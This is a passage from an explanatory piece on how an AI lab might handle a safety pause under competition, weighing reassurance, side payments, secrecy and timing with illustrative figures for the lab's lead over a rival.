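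The rival may still think the pause is a trick, or that the lab will use the time to lobby for rules against it. **Reassurance** means giving the rival a reason to believe otherwise. The lab could publish its safety methods, but some of them might help the rival build models faster. If publishing shortens the lab's lead by half a month, it has to raise the chance that the rival joins the pause by 17 percentage points to make up for the loss. If the two companies' efforts are strategic substitutes, convincing the rival that the pause is real will only encourage it to press on.

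**Side payments** work best on actors who don't feel strongly about the plan. The cloud provider in the example only wants someone to pay for its chips. Paying it to keep them idle saves the lab 0.2 months of lead on average, so if the lab values a month of lead at $100 million, it should be willing to pay up to $20 million.

With **secrecy**, the lab gives up the chance of cooperation to avoid exploitation. If only the cloud provider notices the pause, customers don't leave and the rival has no reason to speed up, but the rival can't join either. The average lead is then 0.8 months, against 1.4 for a public pause. Secrecy would be the better choice if the rival were unlikely to join and likely to speed up. The lab would also lose some trust if the pause became known later.

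Finally, the lab can choose its **timing**. For example, it could wait until the rival also needs time to fix a security problem. If waiting two months raised the chance of a joint pause from 30% to 50%, the average lead would rise by 0.6 months. But the lab would spend those two months training a model whose safeguards it already considers too weak.
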